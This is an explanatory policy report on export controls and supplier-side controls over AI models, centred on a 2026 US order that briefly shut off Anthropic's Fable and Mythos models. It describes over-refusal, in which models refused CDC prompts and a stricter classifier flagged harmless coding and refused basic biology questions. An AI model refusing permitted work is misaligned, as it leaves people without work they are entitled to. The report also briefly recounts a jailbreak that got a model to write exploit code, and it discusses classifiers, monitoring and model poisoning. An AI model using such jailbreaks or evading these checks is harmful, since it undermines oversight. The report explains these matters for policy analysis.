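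An AI model needs no spare parts because its weights don't wear out. A government can copy them for almost nothing, so a single delivery could supply a whole army, though the computers that run the model do need replacing. The F-35's signature check also doesn't automatically apply to AI models. A government that runs the weights on its own computers can retrain the model or remove its refusals, unless the supplier delivers it on locked hardware.

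An AI model is easier to check than F-35 mission data in one respect, because whoever holds the weights can test it at home as often as they like. F-35 users are not allowed to test their mission data this way. Testing could still miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

Customers who can use an AI model only through the cloud depend on its supplier more than F-35 operators do, as if the jet needed permission from a server in the United States before each take-off. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026, its customers had no older copies of them to fall back on and far less time than the thirty days a squadron can operate without ALIS.

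## How do export controls cut off software and AI models already in use?

Export controls let a government cut off a program already in use abroad by ordering the supplier, under threat of criminal penalties, to withhold licence keys, updates and account access. The government can seldom reach the customer's computers itself, but the supplier often can, because it controls all three.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. Most of these exports need no licence. A company needs one when BIS has listed the item as too sensitive for the destination, or when the company knows the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

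### What counts as an export

Sending a program abroad is an export, whether it goes over the internet or on a disk. BIS rules also cover transfers from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or use within one foreign country. A foreign ministry that lawfully receives a listed program may therefore need American permission to pass it to its own intelligence service.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer at its office in California, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners who are lawful permanent residents of the United States. For software, it covers source code but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. The engineer may therefore use a program even if the company isn't allowed to show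 her its source code.

The rules restrict uses as well as destinations. Section 744.22 requires a licence for any export that the exporter knows is meant for military intelligence work in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS refuses these applications by default. The section also lets BIS notify a company that particular exports need a licence because the risk of diversion to such work is unacceptable.

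Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. BIS can send it privately, without asking for public comment, and it binds the company at once. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

### How a licence key becomes an export

In December 2024 BIS added a provision on licence keys in its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that software now counts as exported again each time the supplier provides a key. *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, by Barnes & Thornburg, notes that this includes renewal keys.

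The provision matters most when the law changes after a sale. If the supplier already has a licence for the software, that licence covers the key. But if BIS first imposes a licence requirement after the sale, the supplier needs permission for every key it issues from then on.

Suppose a ministry buys a program in January with a key that lasts a year, and BIS imposes a licence requirement in June. The program keeps running until the following January, when the key expires and the supplier can't renew it without a licence. With a thirty-day key, the program would stop by July. A customer with a permanent key would lose only updates and support, since each new version is another export. A customer who uses the program through an account on the supplier's servers could lose all access the same day.

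### Chip-design software for China

Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and a division of the German company Siemens supply most of the software used to design computer chips. Most Chinese firms could buy this software without an American licence until 23 May 2025, when BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" letter. The letter required Cadence to get a licence whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May.

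Synopsys told its staff to stop sales and services in China and take no new orders, and it closed its support website to Chinese customers. Siemens restricted Chinese customers' access to some of its software and technology.

It is unclear how many programs stopped working. Chip designers often license their tools for several years, so most could probably keep running what they had installed, though without fixes or technical help. A firm whose license key expired in June, or that needed more copies to finish a project, was much worse off.

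BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, forty days after the letter to Cadence, and the companies restored access. The software and its Chinese users were no safer by then. The United States gave up the restriction as part of a trade truce because it cared more about getting China to ease its own controls on rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

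Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic made Fable available to the public with classifiers that block hacking requests, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, found a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that worked on Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

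After the US government learned of the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which it received on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide" or gave it to any foreign person (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The requirement applied "until further notice" and gave customers no time to prepare. Anthropic shut off both models within hours.

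The letter did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking account holders would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee might use the models through a company's internal tools without logging in to Anthropic. Shutting out everyone was the safe choice because one prohibited user could expose Anthropic to prosecution.

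The shutdown also covered Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, the cloud platforms through which other companies resell Claude. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had a weaker substitute. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two new models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

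| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions could regain access |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide, with a stricter classifier | Approved American institutions, while Anthropic negotiated access for other partners |

### Why Commerce acted, and what Anthropic objected to

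Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not set out the evidence, and on 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked him for it in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

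Officials and their allies explained the order more fully elsewhere. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that he credited such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce office.

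Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities. When the company later tested other models on the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the trade publication CyberScoop, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, also found nothing cutting-edge in the abilities Amazon described. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable from Chinese spies would not have denied them that ability.

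The government's worry was still reasonable, because only the safeguards protected the public from Mythos's hacking skills, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak that would defeat them all. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between testing what a model adds to the tools already available and testing only whether it has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks the second, broader test has more force than its critics admit, because no government can take back a capability once it has spread.

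But the broader test would catch nearly every advanced model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the company changed them. If so, CAISI, which Kessler credited with assessing such risks, did not share the alarm, at least by the end.

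The order was also far broader than the stated danger required. It shut out Britons and Canadians, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the flaw. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, noted that the same bureau was letting American companies sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

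Some observers suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence work, after it refused to drop its limits on military use. Others thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The public record doesn't settle the motive, but a grudge can't be the whole explanation, because the government acted on the Amazon report within days.

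### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let the company provide Mythos to a list of approved institutions, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that foreign governments and companies got no date for access.

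Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models for testing and to provide computing power for government research.

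Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the cloud platforms got the model back soon after 1 July, and that some users complained it was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

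A foreign ministry that had been using Fable for routine programming got back a more restrictive product because of talks between its supplier and another government. An export order had changed a technical control for every customer, including those in the United States.

### Is an account on a server an export?

Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is doubtful whether the law allows this. Its authority depends on what the customer receives. The case for control is clearest for model weights, because sending them abroad is like sending a program, but ordinary Fable users never receive the weights.

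The model's answers do reach the user. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so an answer containing working attack code might be covered. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking.

Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software that stays on the supplier's servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that merely having the chance to see technology does not count as receiving it.

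Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory might copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay replies that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though a programmer can work back from it to something like source code. This reply applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For a ministry overseas, the issue is whether anything controlled left the country. Cloud companies have data centres around the world, and Commerce would have a much stronger case if one of them had put the weights on machines abroad.

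The letter's legal basis had other gaps. The military intelligence section covers only certain countries' services and, according to the essay, probably does not support a ban on all foreigners. Lutnick also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology. The House members asked whether he had followed the consultation process for such controls. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

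None of this helped Anthropic on 12 June. A company facing criminal penalties usually complies first and argues afterwards, and Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue over the order. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that an open fight with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

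### What could a foreign government have done?

A foreign ministry that lost Fable on 12 June had several legal routes, but none was likely to restore the model within eighteen days.

To get a licence, the ministry would have needed Anthropic to apply, because only someone in the United States can apply to export from there. The export rules give officials up to ninety days to decide the application or refer it to the President. The section Lutnick cited also carries a presumption of refusal, which makes sense for Russian military intelligence but makes very little sense for the British government.

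The ministry could have sued Anthropic for breach of contract, but suppliers' terms commonly excuse them from performing when the law forbids it, and no American court would order a company to commit an export crime. A court in the ministry's own country might view American law differently, but Anthropic would risk prosecution at home if it obeyed that court. At best, the ministry might have recovered fees for the days it lost.

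Sovereign immunity would have been an obstacle to suing the United States in the courts of the ministry's own country, because only governments control exports. A complaint to the World Trade Organization normally begins with sixty days of consultations, and the organization's rules contain an exception for national security.

An American court was the most promising place to challenge the order itself. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and some of whose developers are Canadians working in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Lutnick lifted the order a week later.

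A foreign ministry would have had a harder case than Legion. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials plainly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. American courts have held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional right to free speech. As an American company, Legion could at least argue that the government was restricting its access to information.

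Diplomacy was faster than any of these. Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive were both due that week at the G7 summit in France, where allied leaders could complain in person. European officials did complain about depending on Washington, though American institutions still regained access first. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. That is probably right, since the order also cut off Americans, but a European ministry still lost the model.

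A government that already held the model's weights could have kept running it. Lutnick's letter covered transfers within a foreign country, so American law would have forbidden that government from passing a copy to a new user. The United States could have done little to enforce this against a foreign state except withhold something else the state wanted, as it does with arms.

### Reviews before release

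The government's next step was to review models before release. An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, called for a voluntary arrangement. Under it, developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to thirty days and then work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal. The wider release followed in July.

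Kessler made clear that the arrangement is not entirely voluntary. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that BIS can restrict a model if its developer ignores the arrangement, and that the companies know this. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. Members of both parties questioned his approach, and the committee's senior Democrat objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

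A review before release is much easier on customers than a recall, because nobody has built a service around the model yet. But it doesn't protect them after release, since Lutnick can still send another letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, the order to shut customers out came only three days after the approved release.

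William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that controls this strict push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. He cites earlier American restrictions on satellites, encryption and night vision equipment. He thinks loose controls are also unsafe, because American technology would end up in China and Russia.

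## Which limits can an AI company build in, and what can each enforce?

An AI company can put a limit in the model, in the software around it, in the customer's account or, if a chipmaker helps, in the hardware. Most of these limits work only while the company, or a partner it trusts, runs the model. Once a government runs its own copy, the company can't watch how people use it or correct a limit that turns out to be wrong. Determined users can sometimes get round any control described here, but the controls also fail when nobody is trying to beat them.

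### Refusals trained into the model

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of forbidden requests and rewarding it for declining them. The model's weights store this behavior, so it works wherever the model runs, including on a classified network with no connection to the internet or the supplier.

A model can base a refusal only on the request, the earlier conversation and any attached files. It has no reliable information about who is asking. Training also doesn't produce a firm rule, so a model may decline one request and answer another that means the same thing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, notes that models can give answers that diverge from their trainers' goals.

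Refusals can also block legitimate requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The order doesn't identify the prompts, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases probably asks many questions that a public model has reason to decline. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. National security agencies use a separate line of models called Claude Gov, which Anthropic tailors to their work.

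Fixing a bad refusal is slow if it requires changing the model. Anthropic can't patch Claude the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. A customer that has the weights and the necessary skill can retrain the model without the supplier, and can remove the refusals the supplier wanted as well as the ones nobody wanted.

### Classifiers and false alarms

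The supplier sets the score at which a classifier blocks a request or reports it to a reviewer. Retraining the classifier or moving that threshold takes days or weeks and doesn't require changing the model. Anthropic built a new classifier for Fable during the shut-off of June 2026.

Whoever runs the servers controls any classifier running on them. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. A blocking classifier would keep working on an isolated network, though the supplier would need someone with access to that network to read the results and install updates.

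Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a government sends 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are forbidden. The classifier detects 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones:

- The classifier correctly flags 95% of 100 requests, which is 95.
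- It wrongly flags 0.1% of 9,999,900 requests, which is about 10,000.
- Out of about 10,095 flags, 95 are right, or 0.94%.

This classifier handles 99.9% of all requests correctly, and 99% of its flags are still mistakes.

If the supplier uses the classifier to block requests, about 10,000 harmless ones fail every day. An office worker can rephrase a blocked memo, but an officer planning a rescue may not have time. If the supplier uses it only to report requests, people have to review the flagged ones. At five minutes each, that is about 840 hours of work a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. On a classified network, all of them would need security clearances.

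Cutting false alarms helps much more than improving detection. With a perfect detection rate, the classifier would find 100 forbidden requests instead of 95, and still under 1% of its flags would be right. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.001% of harmless requests, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and nearly half its flags would be right.

A supplier can get some of this improvement by sending flagged requests to a slower, more careful second check. Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones, which two or three people could review. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, classifiers often misclassify the same requests, so the real gain would be smaller.

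Monitoring a smaller group also reduces false alarms. If all 100 forbidden requests come from one intelligence unit that sends 10,000 requests a day, the original classifier raises only about ten false alarms there, and around 90% of its flags for that unit are right. But the supplier has to know which unit sent each request, and a government may not want to share that.

### Facts that are missing from the request

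Forbidden surveillance requests often look the same as permitted ones, although the false alarm calculation assumes they look different. An analyst might upload 500 phone numbers with call records and ask which people seem to belong to the same group. That may be lawful if the numbers belong to foreign soldiers abroad, or if a judge has issued a warrant, and unlawful if they belong to protesters in Ohio. The text could be identical in all three cases. The warrant is in another system or on paper, and training a model doesn't give it access to the warrant.

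Contract terms often depend on facts like these. OpenAI published a term, added to its Pentagon deal in March 2026, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. To apply this term to the 500 phone numbers, a classifier would need to know the people's nationalities and the analyst's intention. The contract also requires intelligence work with private information to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose, but the request may not mention any purpose.

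Limits on weapons raise the same problem. OpenAI's terms bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. When a program uses a model to rank possible targets in a set of photographs, the model can't detect whether an officer will check the ranking before anyone fires.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the relevant facts either. During its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic warned that using Claude for surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended."

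A supplier could require analysts to enter a warrant number or another legal authority before such a request goes through. An analyst who made a false entry would still get an answer, but the entry would be recorded, and the analyst would at least learn from the form that a rule exists. The supplier could also connect the model to the government's own database of warrants. That would catch honest mistakes, but a government could still control the check through its control of the database.

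A request for working code to attack a power station is much easier to recognise. Even then the supplier may need to know who is asking, because a military cyber unit might have permission to write such code. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations.

### Accounts

An account gives the supplier some of that missing information by identifying the customer. The supplier can set different filters for different accounts, cap their volume and close them. It can also compare an account's requests over time and find patterns that a classifier scoring them one by one would miss.

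Account controls work well for limits on who may use a model. When the Pentagon and OpenAI amended their deal in March 2026, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI could enforce this by not opening accounts for those agencies, without judging the purpose of any request.

The supplier loses the power to close a user's account when another company provides the platform. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so those partners dealt with the users. On an isolated network, the government or its contractor manages the logins, and the supplier can't close one from outside.

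Closing an account stops lawful work as well as the forbidden kind, unless the supplier can separate the two. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate its American users from foreign ones, so it shut out all of them. GSA's standard terms usually bar suppliers from suspending an American agency's account.

### Cloud-only deployment

Keeping the weights on cloud servers lets the supplier run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts, though it enforces little by itself. It also keeps the model out of devices that must work offline.

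OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified systems this way. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model. It also argues that the model can't power fully autonomous weapons under the deal, because it would have to run on a computer in or near the weapon (an edge device).

That argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its link to base, but less so for one with a working satellite connection, which could act on answers from a distant server. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that cloud networks can run automated decision systems too, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. A customer worried about losing service would see that as a drawback.

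Cloud-only deployment is possible on a classified network, because a cloud company can build a data centre that connects to nothing else. OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco can't monitor the classifiers on such a network remotely, so staff inside it have to do so. OpenAI's public description doesn't cover what those staff may report to colleagues outside.

In an internal memo that leaked to the press and is in the court record, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater." His company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the remark. However, outsiders cannot test the classifiers, so OpenAI's confidence in them is also hard to check.

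### Staff who work with the customer

OpenAI's deal puts engineers with security clearances alongside the government's teams and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop." These engineers can ask what a project is for and whether a judge has approved it, which no classifier can do. On-site engineers also suit an isolated network better than any remote control does.

The government decides who gets a clearance and what each person may see, and it can take the access away. A few dozen engineers can't follow millions of requests. An engineer who sees something troubling may be unable to tell uncleared colleagues at OpenAI or describe it in open court.

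A supplier can also annoy its customer by asking how its model is used. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, its complaints included that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. The executive had raised the question with a software contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

Getting approval from the supplier's staff would take time that a military may not have, for example when a missile is already in the air. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

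### Withholding new versions

A supplier that has handed over a copy of its model can still refuse to supply the next one. This works on any network because the supplier doesn't need a connection to the customer's systems. But the supplier learns nothing about how the customer uses the model it already has, and the customer can keep using that model.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute that a deployed Claude Gov model is static, meaning it doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A military could therefore keep using it indefinitely for a purpose Anthropic forbids, though the model would become increasingly outdated.

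The Pentagon worried that a new version might have something hidden in it. In a court declaration on 17 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude or alter it before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from updated models. The government's lawyers later called this risk "model poisoning."

The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it on these systems. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with baselines for the model. These tests would probably catch a new version that refused to help with targeting, but would much less reliably catch one that misbehaved only in a rare situation. The court observed that many defence software suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, so the risk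 isn't unique to Anthropic.

Testing also limits the restrictions a supplier can openly add. If Anthropic trained stricter refusals into its next model, the Pentagon could find them in testing, reject the new version and keep the old one.

### Three defence deals compared

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and made deals with OpenAI in February 2026 and Google in April 2026. The three arrangements divide control very differently.

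| | Claude Gov (Anthropic) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the Pentagon uses the model | A static copy, through partners' platforms | Cloud only | Through an online interface, including on Google's servers |
| Limits on use in the contract | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Any lawful government purpose |
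| Who controls the filters | No blocking filter; a monitor records scores that Anthropic can't read | OpenAI | Google, which reportedly agreed to adjust them at the government's request |
| What the supplier can see | Nothing directly | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI | Not public |
| How the supplier can stop a use | It can't; it can withhold the next version | Block requests or terminate the contract | No veto over lawful operational decisions |

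The evidence behind the columns is uneven. The facts about Claude Gov come from a court record, and the government did not dispute them. OpenAI's column relies on the company's own description of its contract. Google's column relies mainly on a report in The Information, which Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* summarises. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the press, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

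Anthropic had the strictest written limits but the least power to enforce them. Its usage policy banned two uses outright, and the court called that policy a purely contractual limit. OpenAI accepted looser terms in exchange for control over the system. Its limit on autonomous weapons follows existing Pentagon rules on human control and is not the flat ban that Anthropic wanted. But OpenAI kept the ability to refuse a request, which Anthropic had given up. OpenAI said at the time that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and the court record supports this for Claude Gov.

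Which approach is better depends on the breach. If an official openly proposed a surveillance programme, Anthropic's wording would leave less room for argument. Only OpenAI would have any chance of noticing a programme that an official started without disclosing it, and its classifiers would have to find 100 requests among 10 million.

Google seems to have kept the least control over how the government uses its AI. Its contract denies it "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making," according to the Washington Examiner. Google may run the servers and the filters, but if it has promised to loosen the filters on request, they restrict the government only until it objects. The filters could still prevent accidents, and a formal request to loosen them would leave a record of who wanted the change. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that Google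 was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

More than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified work, because harmful uses might happen without employees knowing or being able to stop them. Google answered that it supports a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Its spokesperson said that providing access to the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

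### Encrypted and signed weights

A supplier can hand over a model and keep some control by encrypting the weights. The customer stores a scrambled file, and only a chip with the right key can unscramble it and run the model. In a typical design, the chip keeps the key and the readable weights in a protected part of its memory, where the customer's administrators can't copy them. Before sending the key, the supplier requires attestation, a signed message from the chip that lets the supplier verify what the chip is and what software it is running.

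A digital signature lets anyone check that the weights are exactly the ones the supplier released. This mainly protects the customer against tampering. The signature restricts the customer only if the hardware will not run unsigned weights, much as an F-35 would not run altered software if it checks signatures in the usual way.

Together these techniques could stop a ministry from retraining a model to remove its refusals, or from passing a copy to another agency. They don't show the supplier what the ministry asks the model. The supplier writes the rules for releasing keys, but it depends on the chipmaker to have built the protected memory properly. A flaw in that memory would expose the readable weights, and the supplier could not take back a leaked copy.

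On an isolated network, the supplier has to deliver the decryption key in advance, as it does with a software licence file. It can't withdraw the key later, but it can set the key to expire. A military is unlikely to accept an expiry date on something it needs in a war. In describing its Pentagon deal, OpenAI relies on keeping the weights in the cloud and doesn't mention encrypting them for the customer.

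### Location checks and licences in chips

AI companies mostly buy their chips from others, above all Nvidia, and the pressure to build controls into those chips comes from American officials and legislators who want to keep advanced chips out of China. These controls can show where a chip is, but not whether its owner is using it to run a translation service or a secret police database.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes satellite positioning built into the chip, signals sent to the chip and back, and geofencing, which limits what the chip can do outside a permitted area.

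The return signal, or ping, has attracted the most interest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a message that proves its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds of the signal being sent puts the chip within 500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing could not appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, more than 4,000 kilometres away, because its reply to a landmark there would take at least 40 milliseconds.

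A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, so an honest owner may fail the location check. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart but good enough to show that a chip isn't in China. The check doesn't show who is using the chip, though, and a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

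Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, planned a bill to stop chips from booting up without a proper export licence. A chip that needed a current licence to start would be a kill switch for every model that ran on it, whoever made the model.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch and should never have one. Its main argument is that a mechanism for disabling chips remotely would be a security risk, because it would give hackers a single target and Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

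The security argument is strong against a hidden switch in every chip but weaker against a licence check that the buyer knows about and accepts, of the kind business software has used for decades. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers might choose another supplier. Its assurance that no switch exists is as hard for a foreign ministry to verify as the denials about the F-35.

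Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location for American audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't specify which chip models the requirement covers. According to Voltgrid News, the attestation that the tool relies on works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. The tool reports on chips but doesn't disable them, so it fits Nvidia's stated position, although a neocloud that doesn't consent to it would have to go without the chips.

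Congress may soon go further and require exporters of advanced chips to be able to verify where the chips end up. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would do this, in May 2025. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the act would cost the government about $12 million by 2031.

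The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives said in private technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

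CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the draft of the bill it examined would prohibit any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and would leave harsher measures, such as slowing chips down, for a later study. Text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

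According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), by 4 December 2026 the bill had the last approval it needed to join the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It was not yet law. The same package would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which a location check alone can't detect.

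A military data centre with no outside connection couldn't respond to a ping. The bill's supporters say that owners of offline chips could accept periodic inspections instead, and Newsroom America reports that company attestations would be another option. Inspections of a foreign ministry's isolated network would be similar to those that buyers of American arms already accept, in which an inspector counts the equipment but doesn't learn what it is for.

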